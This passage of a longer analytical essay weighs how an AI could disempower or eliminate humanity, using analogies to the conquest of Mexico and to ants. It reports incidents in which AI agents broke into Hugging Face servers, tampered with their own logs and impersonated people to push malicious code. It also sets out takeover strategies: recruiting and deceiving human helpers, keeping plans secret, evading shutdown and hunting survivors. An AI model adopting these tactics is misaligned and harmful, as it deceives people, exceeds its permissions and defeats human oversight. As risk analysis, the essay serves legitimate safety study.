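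The agents often coordinated poorly. They duplicated each other's experiments, overwrote shared files and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. The investigators find it hard to say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

This was also an easy case for cooperation. Almost all the agents faced the same test and the same scorer, and one agent's success didn't hurt the others. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI believes they learned to communicate in training that rewarded agents for working together. Karnofsky's scenario requires AI systems from different companies to side with each other against people, possibly while competing for the same chips, and the incident didn't test that.

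Some uncertainty comes from the investigation itself. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information, although the investigators say they disclosed any important removals. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They could not rule out that a model which had joined the attack would describe it misleadingly.

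The agents depended on OpenAI throughout, since OpenAI started every one of them and they ran on its machines. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators do not know why, but suspect that something outside the agents' control shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

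Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, still puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that this is his personal judgement, and that one incident cannot establish the rate of future catastrophes. The incident is no better evidence for a high estimate than for a low one.

### Amdahl's law

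Adding copies speeds up only the work that they can divide among themselves. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this point about processors in 1967. If a share $s$ of a project has to happen in sequence, and $n$ copies split the rest evenly, the project goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s+\frac{1-s}{n}}.$$

If 10% of the work must run in sequence, 1,000 copies finish it 9.9 times as fast as one copy, and a million copies finish it just under 10 times as fast.

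| Copies | Speed-up if 1% must run in sequence | If 10% must | If 50% must |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

The part that must run in sequence may be thinking, where each step depends on the one before, or it may be waiting for something physical. Faster copies help with the first but not the second. Let $p$ be the time that one person would need for the work that copies can share, $q$ the time for thinking in sequence, and $w$ the time spent waiting. Then $n$ copies that each think $k$ times as fast as a person will take

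$$T = w + \frac{q}{k} + \frac{p}{nk}.$$

Suppose a ten-year project consists of eight years of work that copies can share, one year of thinking that must be done in sequence, and one year of waiting for a factory. A thousand copies thinking at human speed would finish it in just over two years. According to AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. Those copies would finish the project in about one year and one week, and spend nearly all of that time waiting for the factory.

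Waiting took up much of the time in the eradication campaigns; increasing production of sterile screwworm flies, for example, took 19 months. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents went from first gaining access to running their own code on the company's servers in about half a day. Software responds in seconds and nobody has to ship anything, so breaking into computers suits large numbers of copies unusually well. The speed of that attack is therefore a poor guide to how fast the same agents could build a chemical plant or clear an island.

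Amdahl's law can also make copies look weaker than they are, because it assumes that the project stays the same. A large group might reorganize the work and try many things at once. If an experiment takes a year and has a 5% chance of success, someone running one at a time will need 20 years on average. A group that runs 100 at once has a 99.4% chance that at least one works in the first year. *Contra EY* argues against rapid progress in nanotechnology because it would require slow trial and error, and running experiments in parallel would answer part of that argument. But the group would need 100 sets of equipment, which copies on a server can't supply, and the 99.4% figure holds only if the experiments succeed or fail independently.

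### Same knowledge, same mistakes

Copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently. For example, the agents' mistaken idea about the scorer came from a paper about the test and spread across the message board, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist. Each agent stopped running once it had submitted an answer, so none could return to correct the others.

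If the errors of any two copies have a correlation $\rho$, then averaging the judgements of $n$ copies is only as good as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, which is only an illustration, 700 copies are worth about five independent advisers. More copies would hardly help, because the number can never exceed $1/\rho$. A large group of copies is therefore better at getting through a lot of work than at noticing that the work is pointless.

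The same similarity has advantages. Agents often understood each other's cryptic messages at once, and the investigators suggest this was because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar tasks. A new copy also starts with everything the model learned in training, whereas a person takes about 20 years to become a useful engineer. At 35 tokens a second, a copy produces words about four times as fast as Epoch AI assumes a person thinks them. Because it can work through the night, it would produce nearly 13 human working days' worth of words in 24 hours. GPT-5 needed many more tokens for the software tasks than that comparison assumes, so a day's output on those tasks would equal between about 0.4 and 3.8 human working days.

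However, copies do not automatically share what they learn while working. The agents had to write it down for one another, and sent at least 5,855 files and tens of thousands of messages. A group of 1,200 agents has about 719,000 possible pairs, far too many for each agent to keep up with all the others. The main message list grew so long that agents began setting up separate mailboxes.

### Power and visibility

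Each copy also needs a share of a chip and the electricity to run it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computers could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, as much as 1.5 million American homes. If its chips used power at the same rate a few months earlier, the 7 million digital workers needed about half a gigawatt, or 76 watts each. A billion of them would need 76 gigawatts, 40 times OpenAI's capacity and about a sixth of US electricity use. That figure would be lower with more efficient chips and higher with harder tasks.

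Buildings that use so much power are difficult to hide. Karnofsky concedes that if AI systems were obviously trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are. He expects the systems to avoid this by acquiring property through human allies, or by doing their own work on a company's servers while appearing to work for the company.

Events at OpenAI make the second possibility more credible. OpenAI owned the servers but linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board. On 4 July the agents' traffic caused an outage, but the people who dealt with it did not realize what the messages meant. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

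Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the test runs and later locked the research model away. People can do this as long as the copies run on machines they control, so noticing in time is harder. The agents in July were not trying to avoid human attention. Some tampered with the records of their own actions, but in every case Wijk and colleagues saw, they reasoned about fooling the automated scorer. Copies that tried to deceive the people watching them might go unnoticed for longer.

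## Getting others to do the work: the conquest of Mexico and trials of AI persuasion

Copies of an AI model on a server cannot carry bait, shoot goats or build a factory, but they might get people to do these things. Persuasion lets an agent use other people's labour and transport instead of its own. In August 1521, about 1,000 Spaniards captured Tenochtitlan, the island capital of the Aztec Empire, after recruiting a far larger number of indigenous allies.

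### The fall of Tenochtitlan

Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, according to Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts. Macmillan's textbook *Spanish Conquest in the New World* gives 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon. The Aztec Empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in the capital.

Many people in central Mexico resented Aztec rule. The Aztecs took tribute from the cities they conquered, and for generations they had fought Tlaxcala, an independent state east of their capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés fought the Tlaxcalans first and then allied with them. He entered Tenochtitlan as a guest, took the emperor hostage and tried to rule through him. In the summer of 1520 the inhabitants drove the Spaniards out, killing many of them, and the survivors took shelter in Tlaxcala.

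According to Kokotajlo, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors for the final assault in May 1521, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The Spaniards were therefore about 1% of their own side. Thousands of allied Tlaxcalan porters also carried the timbers for 13 Spanish boats over the mountains to the lake around the city. The city fell after a three-month siege, according to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*.

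Smallpox had arrived in 1520 with a Spanish expedition sent to arrest Cortés for acting without permission. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives the epidemic as much weight as military resources and strategy in explaining the city's fall. Nobody planned the epidemic, and it killed people without the Spaniards having to find them.

### Conquistadors as precedents for an AI takeover

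Kokotajlo uses the conquest of Mexico and two other cases to argue that an AI would not need godlike technology to take over the world. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a plague and just as a civil war was ending, and captured the emperor in an ambush. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. His enemies also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did.

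In Kokotajlo's view, each of these men had somewhat better technology than his enemies and much more experience of conquest, and that experience made him better at choosing allies and judging when he could break his word. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. By analogy, he imagines a war between two groups of people in which only one has AI advisers. That group wins, and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

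Many historians object that this gives the Spaniards too much credit, because the allies had their own aims and already hated the Aztecs before Cortés arrived. The Tlaxcalans wanted to destroy an old enemy and supplied most of the army that did it. They saw the Spaniards as useful reinforcements.

This also suggests another answer to the question about the 500 warriors. They would have belonged to one of the rival states, and the others might have refused to follow a neighbour. The Spaniards were outsiders, so joining them did not mean submitting to a local rival. An AI might have the same advantage in a dispute between countries.

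Other critics attribute much of the conquest to disease. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox struck Cortés's allies too, that the city's defenders still fought hard, and that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. But Albuquerque, whose case involved no epidemic, also attempted the least, since he took ports and did not try to rule the empires behind them. Kokotajlo does think that disease may have helped the Spaniards turn on their allies after the city fell.

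He also says the conquistadors had few failures to set against these successes. Some were bad, though. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the expedition sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and only four of them made it back. He had guns and horses too, but found no large empire with resentful subjects to recruit.

### What the conquest did not do

Estimates of the population of central Mexico in 1519 range from about 5 million to 25 million. By the early seventeenth century roughly one million indigenous people were left, a fall of 80% to 96%. Epidemics in 1520, 1545 and 1576 caused most of the deaths, and war, forced labour and hunger added to them.

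Even the highest estimate leaves most of the distance to extinction uncovered. Reducing 25 million people to one million means dividing the population by 25, while reducing them to a single person means dividing it by 25 million. On the logarithmic scale that determined the cost of hunting goats, the collapse covered

$$\frac{\ln 25}{\ln 25{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.19,$$

or just under a fifth of the way. The population later recovered, and in Mexico's 2020 census more than 20 million people identified as indigenous.

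The conquerors wanted these people alive to work and pay tribute. Under the *encomienda* system, the Spanish crown granted colonists the right to both from particular communities, and Cortés became one of the richest men in the Americas this way. Each epidemic deprived the colonists of workers. Indigenous lords went on running their towns and collecting tribute for the Spaniards, much as Dutch officials stayed at their posts after the bombing of Rotterdam. The conquest disempowered the indigenous population, and an enormous number of them died, though the new rulers had not intended these deaths and could not prevent them.

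The allies also lost their independence. Tlaxcala kept its local government and some privileges, but under a Spanish king. An AI could likewise recruit one group of people against another and then betray the group that helped it.

This method, however, relies on rivalry, so it would stop working once only one group was left. The AI would have nobody to recruit against that group, whose members would also have seen what happened to the others. For the last stage, the AI would need machines or would have to deceive its remaining helpers about what they were doing.

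### Debate champions against AI

Cortés negotiated through interpreters, mainly a Nahua woman named Malintzin. A language model can talk to millions of people at once in their own languages, and researchers can measure how well it persuades them.

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, such as raising the state pension age, from 0 to 100. They then chatted in writing for a median of 14 minutes with either an AI or a human, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

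The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Other persuaders came from the general public, the top performers in a persuasion tournament, and a British fundraising firm.

| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
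|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted about eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap between them and the AI but did not close it, and no individual persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

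The AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. Debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. With those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of such claims closely tracked how persuasive each group was, although some models' claims were much less accurate than people's.

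So the AI was about as persuasive as a coached champion when it wrote at the same pace, and more persuasive when it could write faster. It might lose part of this advantage in speech, because a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say at an ordinary 150 words a minute, and a listener may interrupt.

### Donations of up to £1

In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers and an AI asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The June preprint reported that the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with the control, and the canvassers by 6.4 pence. The claim that AI was nearly three times as effective as professionals comes from these figures. A revised version of the paper puts the effects at 21.3 and 6.6 pence, a ratio of more than three.

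The ratio of three is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the canvassers' effect in the June analysis ran from 0 to 12.8 pence. The true ratio could be much larger or smaller. The difference between the two effects is more certain, at 10.8 pence with an interval of 6.4 to 15.1.

The donations were also tiny, and Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that they may be weak evidence about real ones. The canvassing team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, an average of £36.50 each, or more than 36 times the experiment's maximum donation.

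Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again, a median of 10 months after the first two experiments and about five months after the others. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. When the researchers gave people another £1 and let them choose again, they could no longer detect an effect on donations. Human persuaders' effects also faded.

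If the effect on attitudes faded at a steady rate, it halved every two to four months. An AI that needed someone's help for years would therefore have to keep talking to them or give them some other reason to help. The experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 AI agents tried to deceive real people into helping them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had given the agents a security challenge. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs of the challenge using seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the open internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

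In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, then used several invented online identities to press one of them to approve the change. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

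Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It also left messages inviting other agents to cooperate, and later agents reused the accounts it had set up. This coordination was looser than in the Hugging Face incident. AISI found no resulting harm but thought that several of the attempts had nearly succeeded and that only human vigilance had stopped them.

The incident is evidence that an agent will try to recruit people by fraud, and that one agent can pose as a crowd with almost no effort. We cannot infer from it how often such attempts would succeed. AISI had given the agent internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete as intended. The investigators could not be sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

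### From a conversation to a workforce

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to stay for the whole conversation. Outside an experiment, an AI first has to get someone's attention. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) considers this harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is modest because the campaign still has to pay to reach people. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026) reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

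A low response rate matters less to an agent that can contact many people. Suppose an AI wrote to 100 million people and 0.9% of them agreed to talk. A thousand copies of the AI could finish those 900,000 conversations, at 14 minutes each, in about nine days. If one conversation in 10,000 produced a real helper, the AI would have 90. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* similarly notes that even a low rate of success can do serious harm when the request is for something criminal. But the other 899,910 people would also have heard the request, and some would report it.

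Linch puts AI's persuasive ability, including its ability to build relationships and mass movements, somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional. He gives more weight to AI's limited effects in the real world than to experiments, but notes that experiments may understate its ability because practical and ethical constraints make it hard for researchers to draw it out fully. A team from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum. The accounts invented personal histories, including one as a rape victim, and changed more minds than about 98% of users did.

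An AI may be able to gain influence without winning arguments with strangers. A contributor to *powerful misaligned ais may be extremely persuasive* expects influence to come mostly from being useful for a long time and controlling what information people see. An Anthropic experiment suggests how that could work. According to UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases*, the company asked 50 professional analysts to advise a fictional farmers' cooperative with help from AI assistants secretly set up to favour particular options. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, whereas Anthropic had expected about 50% without any influence. Of those who had already formed a view, 60% changed it when the assistant disagreed. Only 15% of the analysts named AI as a source of their reasoning.

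Both options were reasonable, so the analysts lost nothing by going along with the assistant. People would probably examine advice to build something dangerous more carefully. But an adviser that many officials trusted could steer a long series of ordinary decisions, each defensible on its own.

Wages are another way to get lasting help. Most employees keep coming to work without anyone persuading them that the company's goals are right, and many know little about what happens to the things they make. An AI with $2 billion a year could hire 100,000 people at $20,000 each. For dangerous work, it would also have to get past the licences, inspections and suppliers' checks that stop human criminals.

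### How many people can keep a secret

Very few people, if any, would knowingly help to kill everyone, so an AI would have to hide its purpose from most of its helpers. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that expected the end of the world, had about 10,000 members in Japan, including trained scientists. Only a small inner circle knew in advance about its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed more than a dozen people.

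The risk of exposure grows quickly with the number who know. If each of $n$ informed helpers has a chance $p$ of revealing the plan in any year, the chance that it stays secret for $t$ years is

$$(1-p)^{nt}.$$

With $p$ at 1%, ten helpers have a 61% chance of keeping the secret for five years, but 100 helpers have only a 0.7% chance. If $p$ were 0.1%, 100 and 1,000 helpers would have those same chances. Choosing more discreet helpers lets an AI safely tell more people, but still far fewer than fought in Cortés's army, where his allies could know the goal because they shared it.

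Keeping helpers ignorant works better. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know they were working on a bomb. Wartime censorship and military security helped keep the project out of the newspapers for three years, but Soviet intelligence still learned about it from scientists who did know.

An AI could improve on this by telling nobody the whole plan, so that no single helper could betray it, though helpers could still notice what they were making. Hiding the purpose would be easiest for work that already has an ordinary use, such as building robots or data centres. It would be much harder in RAND's warming scenario, where workers would produce hundreds of millions of tonnes of a gas for which there was almost no demand.

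## How people differ from ants, and AI systems from people

An AI that meant to kill people would have to hide its purpose from them. Pest controllers don't have to do this, because ants cannot find out that anyone plans to kill them. In most physical respects, though, people are an easier target than ants.

### The two populations

*Research Progress on the Species and Diversity of Ants* counts 14,084 species of ant. Fayle and Klimes report that all ants together have about a fifth of humanity's biomass. There are 2.5 million ants for every person, so an average person weighs about as much as 12 million ants.

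| Property | Ants | People | Effect of the difference on eliminating people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 20 quadrillion | 8.2 billion | slightly easier |
| Species | 14,084 | 1 | much easier |
| Total carbon | 12.3 million tonnes | about 60 million tonnes | almost none |
| Carbon per individual | about 0.6 milligrams | about 7.5 kilograms | easier, because people are easier to find |
| Land occupied | every land habitat outside the polar regions | every continent, but about half of people live on 1% of the land | easier at first |
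| Breeding | a fire ant colony can produce new queens within about a year | over 25 years per generation | easier |
| Food reserves | some species store seeds or honeydew in the nest | about six months of cereals for everyone | harder once most people are dead |
| Shared infrastructure | none between colonies | electricity, fuel, water and transport | easier at first |

The number of individuals matters little here too. In the random-search model from the goat hunts, reaching a 95% chance of killing every ant takes about 40 sweeps, compared with 26 for people. This overstates the difference, because most ants are workers that will never breed, and a colony that loses its queens usually dies out.

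A more important difference is that people belong to one species. Eliminating all ants could take thousands of separate campaigns, whereas people all need much the same air, food and temperature.

People also breed slowly. If 8,200 people survived a catastrophe and then grew in number by 3% a year, which is fast for a human population, they would need about 460 years to reach 8.2 billion again. An agent could therefore wait decades between attacks, and the population would regain little of its former size.

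Better AI would not change any of this biology, but it would make people easier to find. People will also probably depend more on shared systems as they automate those systems.

Unlike ant colonies, human communities share power supplies, so those systems can fail together. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Place to Hide?* that almost all infrastructure and industry rely on electricity. A long blackout across a whole continent would interrupt food storage, transport and the supply of fertilizer, and most cities would quickly run short of food.

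But roughly 700 million people have no electricity at home, and many of them grow much of their own food. Suppose that a permanent worldwide blackout somehow killed everyone else. On the logarithmic scale used earlier for Mexico, that would be

$$\frac{\ln(8.2\ \text{billion}/700\ \text{million})}{\ln(8.2\ \text{billion})} \approx 0.11,$$

or about 11% of the way to extinction. Shared infrastructure makes it much easier to kill most people and hardly affects the cost of killing the rest. An AI that still relied on the same power stations would also be shutting itself down.

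### Where people might survive

Stored food would help the last survivors. The world holds very roughly 850 million tonnes of cereals in reserve, enough to supply 8.2 billion people with 2,100 kilocalories a day for about six months. The same reserve would feed 82 million people for 47 years, though most of it would spoil long before then. Survivors would have to live near the stores, and about half of the grain is in China, but those who did would have time to start farming again.

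Island states have attracted the most research. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, name Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as the nations that appear most resilient to a sudden loss of sunlight. They also studied New Zealand in detail and found that its energy supply is precarious without trade and that it doesn't manufacture enough of the essential components it uses, so its society could break down rapidly even if it had food.

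The food supply is uncertain too. According to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, New Zealand's current production of frost-resistant crops could not feed all its citizens after a nuclear war. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* concludes that cheap foods based on existing technology could provide adequate diets even in the most extreme cases, but that without preparation, the collapse of agriculture would lead to mass starvation.

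These studies assess whether a society could keep functioning or feed everyone, which is a much higher standard than avoiding extinction. If New Zealand could feed only a tenth of its people, about 500,000 would still be alive.

Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on nuclear war, asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions, pandemics and several kinds of infrastructure failure. They found no place resilient to all of these, though Australia was resilient to the widest range. Isolation, food self-sufficiency, good government and decentralization helped most often. The review is only a rough guide to individual countries, because a single mention in the literature was enough for a factor to count, and the reviewers themselves inferred some of the countries.

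Isolation can protect a population from an epidemic. In November 1918 a ship from New Zealand brought influenza to Western Samoa, where about a fifth of the population died. The governor of American Samoa, about 80 miles away, had heard of the epidemic by radio and imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of the disease. The quarantine depended on the warning arriving before the disease did. Boyd and Wilson (2020) say in *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* that researchers have barely explored how fast a country could close its borders once a threat appeared elsewhere.

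Research on refuges mostly concerns hazards that do not search for survivors. American Samoa kept influenza out with a quarantine, but an AI could wait until a quarantine was lifted. It could also use the same research to choose which islands to check first. Refuges therefore make extinction much harder to cause for an AI that has one chance to attack, but they are less of an obstacle to one that has aircraft, robots and plenty of time. This protection would shrink as AI became better at acting in the physical world.

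### Noticing an attack and switching off the power

Ants respond to danger by releasing alarm chemicals, moving their nests and sometimes keeping infected members away from the rest. But fire ants in one county cannot learn that people are baiting fire ants in the next, and workers carry the bait home because they cannot tell that it is poison.

People can learn of an attack on the other side of the world within minutes, use instruments to detect things nobody can see or smell, and work out who is responsible. This is probably their biggest advantage over ants, because a slow method has to stay secret or leave people unable to respond. An AI that became better at deception would weaken this advantage, although people could use other AI systems to watch for deception.

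People can also fight back. An AI in a data centre needs electricity from a grid that people operate, so they could cut off its power. If they knew which buildings it was using, they could disconnect only those, although many data centres have backup generators. If they didn't know, they might have to black out whole countries, which would also shut down their own water pumps and refrigerators. Governments would hesitate to do that on a suspicion, and some might refuse.

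The threat alone could deter an AI that wanted to keep running. It would become less credible as people came to rely on AI for more essential services, and it would disappear if the AI had its own power supply.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People might also bargain. When someone suggests that a powerful AI would trade with people rather than kill them, a common reply is that people don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Katja Grace (2023) of AI Impacts argues that this reply assumes ants have nothing to offer, or that people could take whatever ants have.

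Grace lists many jobs that people would pay ants to do if they could, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, digging tunnels for new pipes and checking foundations for rot. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar, and she raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass in perhaps three weeks, or about 70 grams a day. Grace guesses that a small cafeteria drops less than 50 grams of crumbs a day, so a colony could clean the cafeteria's floor for $5, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

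On her account, this trade doesn't happen because people can't communicate with ants. Nobody can tell a colony what to do or promise to pay it, and an ant may not remember an agreement for five minutes. Even a very simple deal, such as a plate of honey in the garden if the ants leave the house, would help both sides. An AI could easily offer people such a deal, and people would understand it.

Unlike ants, people can understand a warning and move out of the way, which helps even someone with no skills. An engineer who could warn ants about a reservoir would not have to drown them. An AI is therefore less likely to kill people by accident in a local project, but they would have nowhere to go if it changed the whole planet. Being able to move also protects people's lives better than their freedom, since people who leave whenever an AI tells them to have already lost control of their future.

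Grace concedes that ants can do things people can't, while AI systems may eventually do everything people can. People would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to people now. But AI might become very powerful some time before that. She thinks that if people's position in the meantime turned out to be like that of ants now, they might keep a number of niche uses for a while.

Several commenters on her essay thought this was too optimistic. One pointed out that people can communicate with many animals, including some that understand exchange, but usually own them instead of trading with them. For example, a dog that earns millions in films is given a biscuit. Beekeepers breed their bees, replace their honey with cheap syrup and kill queens that cause trouble. People can communicate with dogs much better than with ants, and they used that ability to train dogs and breed more obedient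 ones. Still, dogs and honeybees are in no danger of extinction, so the objection is more about disempowerment than elimination.

Another commenter listed four conditions for trade with ants. Communication must take little effort, the ants must keep their side of the bargain, there must be useful work they can do reliably, and people must have no way of getting that work done with fewer resources. The commenter expected trade between people and a superintelligence to fail the last condition, because the superintelligence could build machines that did any human job with fewer resources.

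A third brought up comparative advantage. Even an AI that was better than people at everything could gain by giving them the jobs where its lead was smallest and saving its own chips for the rest. The reply was that an AI able to kill people would compare the value of their work with the value of everything they use up.

That comparison depends on what is scarce. Farms cover about 4.8 billion hectares, or 0.6 hectares per person. Solar panels on half of that land would produce an average of about 100 kilowatts per person, enough to run around 65 data-centre chips. If people ate only what today's cropland could grow, they would need a third as much land, which could power about 22 chips per person. So if an AI ran short of land, one person's work would have to be worth more to it than that of 22 to 65 chips to justify the land used to feed them.

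Today's AI companies are short of chips and power connections, and there is plenty of empty desert, so an AI gives up almost nothing by sparing a farm. The incentive to trade with people would weaken as the AI's industry filled the other land and its chips became more capable.

While people still had something an AI needed, they could try to trade it for a small share of the AI's resources later. They would have to trust the AI to honor the deal after it no longer needed them. An AI would have reason to keep its word while others it wanted to deal with were watching, but the Tlaxcalans helped Cortés and still ended up under a Spanish king. Bargaining makes elimination harder mainly while an AI depends on people, and this protection weakens as the AI becomes more capable.

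### Options that ants could not imagine

Trade requires the weaker side to understand the offer. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers what happens when the weaker side cannot conceive of the stronger side's options. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and tells the story through the humans' memoirs.

In one memoir, people feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater beside an ant colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to nests in order to spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before anyone spears it. If the ants understood this, they would think it worse than having no human servants, but they could not have forbidden it, because they have no concept of a farm. In another memoir, the ants avoid such surprises by allowing only actions they would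 recognize. When a fungus spreads, people may steer infected ants away from the nest but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies die.

Conitzer writes about how to make a superintelligence do what people want, but his argument also applies to lists of ways an AI could kill people. An ant listing the dangers from people might include trampling and flooding but would miss slow poison in food. RAND's list of three routes could be incomplete in the same way, which would make elimination look harder than it is.

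A method that its targets cannot imagine still has to reach them. Fire ants cannot conceive of bait, but to eliminate them people have to spread it over every infested hectare, and the American campaign never managed that. People also know more than ants about the limits on such methods. They can be confident that an AI's machines would need energy and give off heat, whatever the machines did, and they could notice how much electricity a new factory was using without understanding the factory.

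This defence is weaker if the gap in understanding is very large. Conitzer considers whether people could follow a superintelligence's reasoning with enough effort and help, even though an ant could never follow a human's. He doubts it, because people have made little progress in a century towards an intuitive understanding of quantum physics. But physicists can predict the results of quantum experiments extremely well without that intuition, and prediction may be enough to recognize a threat. People would have a better chance if they had longer to study an AI's methods, and a faster AI would leave them less time to do so.

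Conitzer also argues that an AI could be dangerous without being as broadly superior to people as people are to ants. It might be far better than people only in speed, scale or engineering, and kill everyone even though it could not keep itself running for a year. He finds this more realistic than the idea that AI will become only slightly more intelligent than people.

### The attackers compared

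The two attackers also differ in their unity, their needs and where they start.

| People attacking ants | AI attacking people | Effect on elimination | As AI improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billions of people in about 200 countries, nearly all busy with other things | Possibly millions of copies of one model | Easier if the copies share a goal | Uncertain, since rival systems may also multiply |
| Benefit from the ants' work in soils, forests and farms | Needs no ecosystem, but needs human industry | Harder for now | Shrinks, and disappears if machines can maintain themselves |
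| Ants had no influence over how human brains developed | People choose its training, and can test, retrain or replace it | Harder | Shrinks if AI learns to pass tests while hiding its goals |
| Control their own homes and food supply | Runs on computers that people own and power | Harder, because people can shut it down | Shrinks if AI gains its own property and power |
| Mostly have to reach ants from outside the nest | May already run systems that people rely on | Easier | Grows as people hand over more work |

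Disagreement among people has hindered their efforts against ants. American regulators, for example, withdrew a fire ant bait that other people wanted to keep using. People might benefit from similar disagreements among AI systems. Most of the agents on the message board joined the Hugging Face attack, but a few refused, and copies of a different company's model might have refused more often or reported the attack. Such disagreements would help less if the rival systems had learned the same goals from similar training.

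Killing all ants would also harm people. *Earth harbours 20,000,000,000,000,000 ants* (2022) explains that many ants move soil and seeds, and limit the numbers of other insects by preying on them. Without ants, some pests would probably multiply. Farmers would have to replace this work or accept losses, so even people who hated ants would have a reason not to kill them all.

An AI's dependence on people is stronger at first than people's dependence on ants, but less permanent. Ants help to maintain an ecosystem that people did not design, and people have no substitute for most of it. An AI depends on an industry whose workers are already trying to automate their own jobs.

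The AI case is unusual mainly because the potential victims build the attacker. People can examine a model before they release it, limit what it can reach and refuse to build a more capable one, whereas ants never had any such control over people. But companies build AI because it is useful, and it is most useful when it has access to the systems that people depend on. Every hospital, bank or power company that connects an AI gives people another reason to keep it running, even when they need to switch it off.
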